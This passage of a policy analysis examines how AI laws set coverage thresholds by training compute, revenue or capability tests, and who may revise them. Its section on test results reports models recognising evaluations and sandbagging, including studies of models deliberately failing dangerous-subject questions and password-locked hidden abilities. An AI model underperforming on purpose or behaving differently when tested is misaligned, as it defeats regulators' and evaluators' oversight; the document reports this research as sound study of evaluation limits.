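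Epoch found no biology model above 10^25 operations either. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, took about 2.2 × 10^24 by the usual formula. In September 2025, scientists at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and Arc kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. But a more dangerous model of this kind would fall below the computing threshold in the state laws and might not count as general-purpose. President Biden's order addressed this gap with its lower threshold for biological models.

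Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, assuming that the computing used in the largest training run keeps growing about 4.6-fold a year. If investment stalls, the forecast falls to about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, it rises to about 80 and 528. These figures cover only notable, publicly known models, and they count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because they share a pre-training run. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

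Most of the newcomers will be well behind the leaders. In Epoch's middle forecast, developers release 162 notable models in 2030, and only 11 of them use more than a tenth of the computing in the largest run. Whether the rest are false alarms depends on whether danger is judged relative to the leading models or by what a model can do. Better training methods should make a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 much more capable than one trained with the same number in 2025. If the worry is help with a known pathogen, the later model may well be more dangerous.

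### How closely computing tracks ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest study of the link between computing and test scores. The three MIT researchers collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from computing, progress shared across the field, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to the individual model.

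Across all 809 models, training compute explained 32% of the differences in performance. Among the models with the highest scores, it accounted for 77% of performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Training compute is therefore a good way to predict which models will be the best in the world, but a poor way to rank the rest.

On the study's estimates, a Calder model that scores 50% with 10^25 training operations should score about 69% with 10^26. But Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If Calder trained a 10th-percentile model with 10^26 operations, a 90th-percentile model could match its score with 2.4 × 10^24. SB 53 could require a report on the first model if its training slightly exceeded 10^26 operations, but would not require one on the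 second.

This study is limited as evidence about dangerous models. MMLU-Pro does not test hacking or laboratory skill. The researchers calculated training compute from parameter and token counts, which leaves out most reinforcement learning. Their data stop in March 2025, just before the relationship between compute and scores began to look less consistent among the top models.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch expected this to be temporary, since OpenAI would want to apply the same approach at a larger scale. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5 have varied, but the figure in its mid-2025 list, 6.4 × 10^25 operations, would put both models under the American threshold. Nobody outside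 OpenAI can be confident of the real numbers.

xAI's Grok 4 had the opposite problem. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any other model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods.

Published compute figures have become less useful since then. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but in July 2026 the largest known training run it listed was still that of the year-old Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026. That seven-month rise was about a third of the gain between GPT-4 and November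 2025. Some developers have probably trained larger models without disclosing it, which would explain part of the rise, but an official who relied on published compute totals would have seen almost no change.

#### Hooker's critique two years later

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of computing thresholds, calling them shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, that more computing does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore improvements made to a model after training.

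When she wrote, there was little evidence at the scale the American laws use, and the first model above 10^26 in Epoch's data did not appear until February 2025. Later results support much of what she wrote about ordinary models. Computing explains only a third of the differences among them, and DeepSeek and GPT-5 are the sort of case she had in mind. She was less right about the leading models of her own day, whose scores depended mostly on scale. Her critique is strongest against a law that treats 10^26 as a measure of danger. It is weaker against a law that uses computing as a first filter, provided the threshold is low enough to include models like GPT-5.

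### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computing developers need each year to reach the same capability. Estimates run from about threefold to sixtyfold, and the difference matters a great deal to a law with a fixed number in it. Suppose Calder's model gains a dangerous ability at 10^26 operations. Another developer will eventually be able to reach the same ability with 10^25:

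| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | About 7 months |

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low computing. On the median line, the computing needed fell 16-fold a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's own judgement, gave 60-fold. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2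 to 200, so he was far from certain of the figure in the title.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method and found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers had few models to work with and called the method "quite unreliable".

A single dataset can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. They also found that the least computing any model needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, those declines average about sixfold and sixtyfold a year.

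The slow figure describes the average improvement, and the fast one describes the record holder. A record may be a fluke, or the developer may have trained its model for that particular test. But the record holder matters more than the average to a lawmaker worried about missing a dangerous model, because a single dangerous model could cause serious harm.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of how fast AI methods improve, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guessed about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and admitted that his guess might change from day to day. The rate is hard to estimate partly because few developers publish how much computing they use. Researchers have also tended to assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. One critic of the author's earlier work argued that, because of this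 assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

He was also puzzled about where such large gains could come from. A tenfold gain each year over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would make the later model a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Two likely explanations are better training data and inventions that help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

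How well a computing threshold works over time depends on which explanation matters more. If the gains come mainly at large scale, small developers benefit less from them, and the threshold will miss fewer dangerous models than the averages suggest. If the gains come from better data, anyone who obtains the data can benefit, and developers can often obtain it from a better model.

### Copied abilities and computing at run time

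Distillation is the clearest way to do that. The Epoch newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. A similar reduction would bring a model that took 10^26 operations down to about 3 × 10^24. BERT was a small model for analysing text, so the ratio for a modern chatbot would probably differ, but DistilBERT makes the example of Marlow's distilled model look realistic.

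The 3% figure excludes the training of the original model. Distillation requires an existing large model with the ability, so it does not help anyone become the first to develop it. A threshold could still cover Calder's model and give officials some warning that smaller copies are coming, but it will not show who is making them.

Developers can also use more computing when a model runs. Suppose Calder's model breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts. If someone runs it 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. These runs require no retraining and add nothing to the model's legal total of operations. Repetition works well for hacking because a program can usually detect whether an attempt succeeded. It works much less well for a pathogen because each failed recipe takes weeks of laboratory work.

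Reasoning models such as o1 do something similar within a single answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. His figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the saving surely varies by task. He cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. Extra computing at run time is the only one of the four that needs no further training.

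The danger also depends partly on the user, because a state intelligence service can make a million attempts, while a lone criminal may manage a few hundred. Calder's own tests should therefore use at least as much computing as a well-funded attacker would.

### What spending predicts, and for how long

OpenAI's total resources have been a steadier guide to its progress than the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the company's computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In the middle of that period, its main model's training run seems to have shrunk. OpenAI was using the chips for experiments and to answer customers' questions, and a test based on spending would have counted most of that use.

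A rich company can also be very good at making small models. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its computing as small developers did, and that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. A rule based on revenue alone, unlike the state laws, would cover Microsoft no matter how little computing its models used.

A high spending threshold will probably cover the first developer to reach a new level of danger. How long that threshold remains sufficient depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The best available measure of this is the lag between the leading closed models and the best open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch used its capability index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated four to eight months that December. In January 2026, Epoch calculated that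 Chinese models, most of which have open weights, had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

If Calder's model became able to plan a serious cyberattack in January, an open-weight model might be able to do the same between April and the following spring. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because a developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at long, messy jobs such as attacking a hospital network.

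Alibaba, one of the main developers of open-weight models, is an enormous company that would meet any of the revenue thresholds. The fact that open-weight models lag by only a few months therefore does not show that poor companies can catch up that quickly. But once Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a group with a few thousand dollars can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and no test of revenue or spending will identify that group. A law can still place duties on the company that released the model, but only if that company does business where the law applies.

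Spending tests bring in harmless models as well, such as Welby's claims model, though probably not many.

### How much a test result can prove

Bommasani and colleagues compare a threshold based on a model's measured abilities to the US limit of 100 parts per million for lead in children's products. Two competent laboratories testing the same toy should get nearly the same result, but two teams testing the same AI model may not. Even when the teams' results agree, it can be hard to say what they mean for public safety.

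#### Exam scores and practical help

In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. From these scores alone, a cautious regulator might have concluded that o3 could make a novice a competent virologist.

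Active Site, a research group, then ran an experiment closer to the real danger. Between June and August 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

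That was about four people against five, so the trial was far too small to settle the matter. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.62, which would be alarming. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

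Together, the two studies suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner with laboratory work. The tests may better predict how much a model could help a trained scientist, because she already has the practical skills and needs only the knowledge.

#### When a model passes everything

Once every model passes a test, the test can no longer show that a model is safe. If Calder's model gets 10% on a virology exam, Calder has quite good evidence that the model is harmless in that field, but a score of 95% shows only that Calder needs a harder exam. Anthropic was in roughly this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out the way it had for earlier models.

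The company's rule of treating a model as dangerous when in doubt is sensible, but it means that more harmless models will get expensive safeguards. Harder tests take time and money. The Active Site trial needed a laboratory, 153 volunteers and eight weeks, and the models it used were no longer the best available by the time the results came out.

Even a fairly good test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose there are 200 models above the computing threshold and ten can really help with a weapon. A test that classifies 90% of each group correctly would flag nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and would clear one dangerous model. The false alarms would be a nuisance if flagged models only had to undergo a security review, but very harmful if they were banned.

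#### The same model with different tools

Practical tests usually run a model with a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. In December 2025, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold could shift scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

Suppose the law requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a hacking test. A developer gets 55% with its own simple scaffold, and an outside tester gets 63% from the same model with a better one. The developer has an interest in using the simple scaffold, because the higher score would oblige it to add safeguards. A rule that lets developers choose the scaffold therefore tends to miss dangerous models. A rule that requires the best known scaffold will have to keep changing,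 because hobbyists and criminals keep inventing better ones after a model is released.

#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from an evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92.

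Some models notice when they are being tested, and this has started to undermine real evaluations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated safety check. Anthropic also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and saw so much awareness of testing that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

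Most of this evidence concerns how a model behaves, such as whether it lies or disobeys, and a model that detects a test may behave better. For capability thresholds, the worry is "sandbagging", where a model does worse than it could. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when told to, fail questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. A dishonest developer could give its model the same instruction before an official test, which is a more immediate problem for a regulator than a model sandbagging on its own.

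Fine-tuning a model before testing it is a partial remedy for hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a little further training on good examples usually brought the ability back. A government tester could try such training on Calder's model before trusting a low score, but only if Calder had to allow it. A tester who can only send the model questions has much less chance of discovering a hidden ability.

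The errors of each trigger compare as follows:

| Trigger | Dangerous models it can miss | Harmless models it can include | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient, distilled or specialised models, and models that gain much of their ability at run time | Old or inefficient models, and large models with narrow uses such as making video | Before training, from the plan for the run |
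| Revenue or spending | Models from small developers, and modified copies of open-weight models | Weak models that belong to rich companies | Before training, from accounts and budgets |
| Capability tests | Models that hide an ability, models tested with a poor set-up, and dangers nobody has written a test for | Models that pass written exams but give little practical help | During training at the earliest, and more reliably once the model is finished |

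## Who may change a threshold, in which direction and how often

By 2029, developers will have bigger data centres, so many more models will be above a threshold of 10^26 training operations than in 2026. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers will also have better training methods, so some models below it may have abilities that only the largest models have now, which is a reason to lower it.

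### The same danger with a tenth of the computing

Suppose researchers find in December 2026 that a model needs 10^26 training operations to be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The table shows how much computing other developers will need for the same ability if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year. Both rates are cautious choices from the published estimates. The last row starts from the largest training run known in mid-2026 and assumes that the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year.

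| | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed, threefold yearly gain | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

An official who wanted to cover every model with this ability would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 by the end of 2028, even at the slower rate. One who wanted to cover only the leading models would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep it at a fifth of the largest run, as it is today. The higher threshold would be 225 times the lower one, or 900 times at the faster rate.

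The officials disagree because the first wants to stop a known danger from spreading to more developers, while the second is looking for new dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would satisfy neither, since it would miss the pathogen models trained with less compute and still cover more than 200 models by 2030 on Epoch AI's middle forecast.

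Lowering the threshold would bring in many small developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations costs less than $8 million and one of 2.8 × 10^24 costs about $2 million. Some universities and many start-ups can afford that. Exempting such organisations is one of the main advantages of counting operations, and a lower threshold would lose it.

A known danger can also shrink as people prepare for it. If Calder's model finds a flaw in hospital software in 2026 and the hospitals fix it, a smaller model that can find the same flaw in 2028 does little harm. This is a fair argument for the law to stop covering old abilities, but a weaker one for pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than distributing a software update.

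### The procedures in the laws and bills

| Law or bill | Who decides | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, by joint resolution | Up or down | Whenever Congress acts |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after advice from a state department | Up or down | Advice every year, starting by January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' notice |
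| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | When technology makes a change necessary |

The House bill from Representative Casar would have the head of a new federal department adjust its 10^25-operation threshold every year.

### An official who can only raise the threshold

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official could issue regulations to raise the computing threshold, and the revenue and spending thresholds for large and very large developers. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether to raise them and publish the decision with reasons. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the first review would be due by March 1, 2029. A final rule published on June 1, 2029 could take effect on November 28 of that year.

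The official must choose the level "best calculated" to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The bill lists factors to consider, including inflation, the cost of training, the effect on covered companies, and advances in hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Inflation and cheaper chips are reasons to raise the thresholds, because fixed thresholds would cover smaller developers over time. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower them. If Marlow showed in 2029 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help a novice make a pathogen, the official would have to consider this but could not lower the threshold from 10^26.

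There is a reasonable case for letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. A start-up that plans to stay below the threshold knows that no official can lower it to cover the company. Only Congress can place duties on more developers, so an administration with a grudge against a small company cannot change the threshold to target it. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and that limited scope should also make the bill easier to pass.

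However, the bill puts no limit on the size of an increase. An official who disliked the law could raise the threshold to 10^29 operations, and even with fivefold growth every year, no developer would reach that for more than three years. A court might find that the official had ignored the criteria, but the case could take a year or two, and judges are often reluctant to overrule an agency's technical forecasts.

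It is also unclear whether the official could correct a mistaken increase. Suppose the official raises the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and then finds that models at 2 × 10^26 are dangerous. The official could argue that lowering it to 2 × 10^26 is allowed because that is still an increase over the number in the statute. A developer could answer that the reviews cover only whether an increase is warranted, so the threshold can never come down. A court would decide this independently, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting the official choose any level at or above 10^26.

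The 180 days' notice does little good when the threshold can only be raised, because a company needs time to prepare for new duties but not to stop performing old ones. The notice period also lets a developer avoid a report by delaying a release. If Calder knew that a higher threshold would exempt it starting November 28, it could postpone an October release until December and not have to publish a report.

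The official would have more discretion over what covered companies must do. The bill requires a yearly review of what safety frameworks must contain and lets the official make those requirements stricter. Over time, the law could cover fewer developers and require more of them, which might be sensible if the danger were concentrated in the largest models.

These judgements take expertise, and the official may have few experts to ask. The LessWrong forum post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office through little more than a definition. The earlier Great American AI Act draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and higher pay for technical staff. Without similar funding, the official would probably rely on the companies for estimates of how quickly training is improving.

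### An official who can move it either way

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a regulation that fills in or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

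A badly chosen threshold does less harm in this system than in the American ones, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below it, and the provider of a model above it could still argue for an exception.

#### Whether Congress could delegate as much

Congress could give an American official the power to raise or lower a threshold, within limits. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate decisions only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court created that test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), when it upheld a tariff law that let the president raise or lower import duties by up to half to offset differences between foreign and American production costs. The Court has upheld most delegations it has reviewed since then, including the Environmental Protection Agency's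 power to set limits on air pollution.

A computing threshold could follow the tariff law closely. Congress could let an official set the figure anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with the aim of covering models that may pose a catastrophic risk. The upper limit would prevent an official from raising the threshold so far that the law covered almost no one, and the lower limit would keep university laboratories from being covered. An official who wanted a figure outside the range would have to ask Congress to change it.

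Congress could not copy the European veto, though. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone. Both chambers would have to pass a measure to overturn a new threshold, and the president would have to sign it. If the official had raised the threshold because the president wanted to free AI companies from the law, Congress would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

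#### Notice and planning

Developers object that planning is difficult if an official can lower the threshold. Calder might design a run of 8 × 10^25 operations to stay outside the law, then learn that the threshold has dropped to 5 × 10^25. Giving 180 days' notice would help. The run takes about 23 days on Calder's 100,000 chips, so Calder would have time to redesign it or hire the staff it needed to comply.

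Calder could also rush to finish the run before the lower threshold took effect, but this would not help much under a rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Under that Act, a new threshold applies to obligations that arise after it takes effect, and a frontier model is one that *was* trained above the threshold. Calder's finished model would therefore become a frontier model when the lower threshold took effect. Calder would not have to write a release report retrospectively, but it would have to report a later theft of the weights.

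In American export controls, the notice period for changing a threshold soon became a problem. In 1997, Congress set a threshold of 2,000 million theoretical operations a second for extra checks on sales of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. The president could raise it, but the new figure could not take effect until 180 days after he reported it to Congress. Ordinary business computers kept passing the threshold during the wait, and in 2000 Congress cut the period to 60 days. By early 2002, the threshold was about 190,000 million operations a second.

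### Leaving the decision to legislators

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition could apply only after both chambers passed a joint resolution and the president signed it, which is nearly as hard as passing a new law.

The best argument for the requirement is that the coverage threshold decides who has legal duties, and voters can remove legislators who set it at the wrong level. A company that opposed a change would have to argue against it in public hearings. When penalties are as severe as the bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day, people should probably be able to find out whom the law covers by reading the statute. The disadvantage is that Congress has not yet passed a first threshold, so developers could reasonably expect it not to pass a second one in time to matter.

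California left changes to the legislature, with expert advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the state attorney general change the definitions by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists removing this power among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Orrick attributes this requirement to fear of "scope creep", in which a fixed computing threshold gradually covers companies that nobody meant to regulate. The department may also recommend lower thresholds.

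The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports. The entry showed no filing as of August 7, 2026.

Under three of the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. These practical criteria favour a numerical threshold for computing or money over a test of what the model can do. They could lead the department to keep a threshold that misses dangerous models because the alternatives are hard to check. The statute also requires the department to listen to academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, some of whom will press for more accurate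 definitions.

Even if legislators immediately accept the advice in the January 2027 report, a bill signed that autumn would normally not take effect until January 1, 2028. If a dangerous ability needed 6 × 10^25 operations when the department wrote its report, and that requirement fell to a third each year, the ability would need only 2 × 10^25 by the time the new definition applied. The department should therefore recommend a figure suited to the year when the new definition will take effect.

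Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its restraint but says the law's usefulness depends on California keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date. A free-market think tank and advocates of stricter rules can thus agree that the definition should change, though they would probably disagree about the direction.

### Who lobbies for which change

Whoever decides will hear mostly from companies, because a developer just above the threshold can save a lot of money if it rises. A member of the public who would be slightly safer with a lower threshold has no similar reason to hire a lobbyist. California's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in this way. Someone with the power to move thresholds in either direction might therefore only raise them in practice.

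A large developer may want a lower threshold, however. If Calder already pays for audits, lowering the threshold would make a smaller competitor pay for them too. An official should be suspicious of a company that asks for a change in either direction.

There are also few independent advisers. The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 had 13 authors, of whom one now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Advisers are entitled to change jobs, and a state needs people who understand the technology, but these moves are a good reason to make an official publish the data behind a new threshold, so that people with no stake in the outcome can repeat the calculation.

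### Letting the number move by itself

A legislature can avoid repeated lobbying over a threshold by writing a formula for adjusting it into the law. The United States does this for mergers. Companies must notify the government before a merger above a certain size, and since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the main threshold each year in line with economic growth. It rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a vote on each increase.

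The same method would suit revenue thresholds. If prices rise 3% a year, a $500 million threshold set in 2026 will be worth about $372 million in 2026 dollars by 2036, and the law will cover smaller companies than lawmakers intended. Official statistics already measure inflation, and no AI company can do much to influence them.

Adjusting a computing threshold by formula is much riskier because nobody knows the right rate. Suppose a law lowered its threshold sixfold each year to match efficiency gains, but efficiency actually improved threefold a year. After four years, the threshold would be 16 times too low. If the law used the 60-fold estimate, the threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to about 4.6 × 10^20 in three years. The EU uses 10^23 operations just to identify general-purpose models, so a threshold that low could cover student projects.

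The AI Kill Switch Act already has a kind of index. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill measures the $100 million cost of training at US cloud prices, so the number of operations that sum represents will change as prices do. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum will buy about 2.9 × 10^26 after 2.1 years. Over the same period, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the computing needed for our pathogen model from 10^26 operations to about 10^25. A dollar threshold keeps small developers out of the law, but on these trends it would exempt more and more computing without anyone changing it, while a dangerous model would need less.

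It would also need a careful definition of the price. Cloud companies charge less to customers who reserve chips for a year than to those who rent them by the hour. If the hourly price were twice the reserved price, the same training run could cost $120 million at the hourly price and $60 million at the reserved price, and the developer would prefer to use the lower figure.

### A line that follows the best models

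A law could also define the frontier by comparison with the best models, so that nobody had to pick a number of operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition is meant to describe which systems outside auditors should examine, and a legislature would have to add a way of measuring how far behind a system is.

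Epoch AI's capability index could supply the threshold. The best score was 153 in November 2025 and 162 in June 2026. Under a one-year rule, a model would have to score at least 153 to count as frontier in November 2026, and at least 162 in June 2027. If Calder's model scored 155, Calder would have duties in November 2026 and lose them by the following June, unless it improved the model.

This rule would cover most of the leading open-weight models, as well as efficient models that a computing threshold misses, such as DeepSeek's R1. The number of covered developers should stay fairly small, because models drop out as better ones appear.

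But Calder would lose its duties even if its model could still help someone make a pathogen. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness. The rule is better for studying new abilities, where the public needs an early warning, than for controlling abilities researchers already know are dangerous.

A developer would also find it hard to know in advance whether it was covered, because coverage would depend on its competitors' progress as well as its own. If OpenAI used its best model only inside the company, the public record would understate the state of the art, and the law would go on covering developers that had fallen more than a year behind. A developer near the threshold could try to avoid coverage by training its model to do slightly worse on the tests in the index. If the law used a private institute's index to determine who had legal duties, a company could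 object that Congress had handed lawmaking to a private body, something the Supreme Court has distrusted since the 1930s. A government testing centre could run the index instead, but it would need access to every serious competitor's models.

A relative computing threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run, would be simpler, but the developer with the largest run often keeps its size secret. One company could also exempt its rivals from the law by training a much larger model. If Google ran 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and Calder's 1.06 × 10^26 model would no longer be covered.

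Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic audit for all frontier developers and a deeper one for those closest to the state of the art. A legislature could similarly use a fixed threshold for basic duties, such as securing the weights and reporting thefts, and one based on distance from the frontier for the expensive duties. Calder would no longer be under continuous outside review when it fell behind, but it would still have to protect a model that could help make a pathogen.

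Their approach to audits would also improve the timing of reviews. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and they want major events to prompt a new examination. A threshold could work the same way. It might rest on the assumption that no model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If a credible test showed that one could, a review would start within, say, 30 days, even if the next scheduled review was 18 months away.

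### The proposals of November 2026

The newest proposals would change what covered developers must do far more than who is covered. In the Carnegie report of November 10, Singer and colleagues treat coverage as an open question. Their summary proposes no new computing or revenue threshold, but it calls for better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. They also defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before making stricter policy, which is a reason to start with moderate thresholds and expect to revise them.

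On November 18, Governor Newsom published recommendations from four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies how law can govern AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would let state officials order an emergency shutdown, license auditors, and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. None of the recommendations it lists would change the threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million.

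Under one proposal, according to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would greatly widen coverage, to include Marlow and every start-up that adapts a small chatbot. The experts may have meant only companies that build frontier models, and legislators will have to choose a definition before the standards can apply to anyone.

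The experts would also make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could later use that figure as a threshold, though disclosure alone wouldn't extend the law to more companies. A company that used 30% of its chips to have AI systems design their successors might deserve attention even if none of its finished models was especially large. California legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

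Representative Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but not the full text. Lau and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast describe her plan without mentioning any change to the federal thresholds or to the official's power to raise them.

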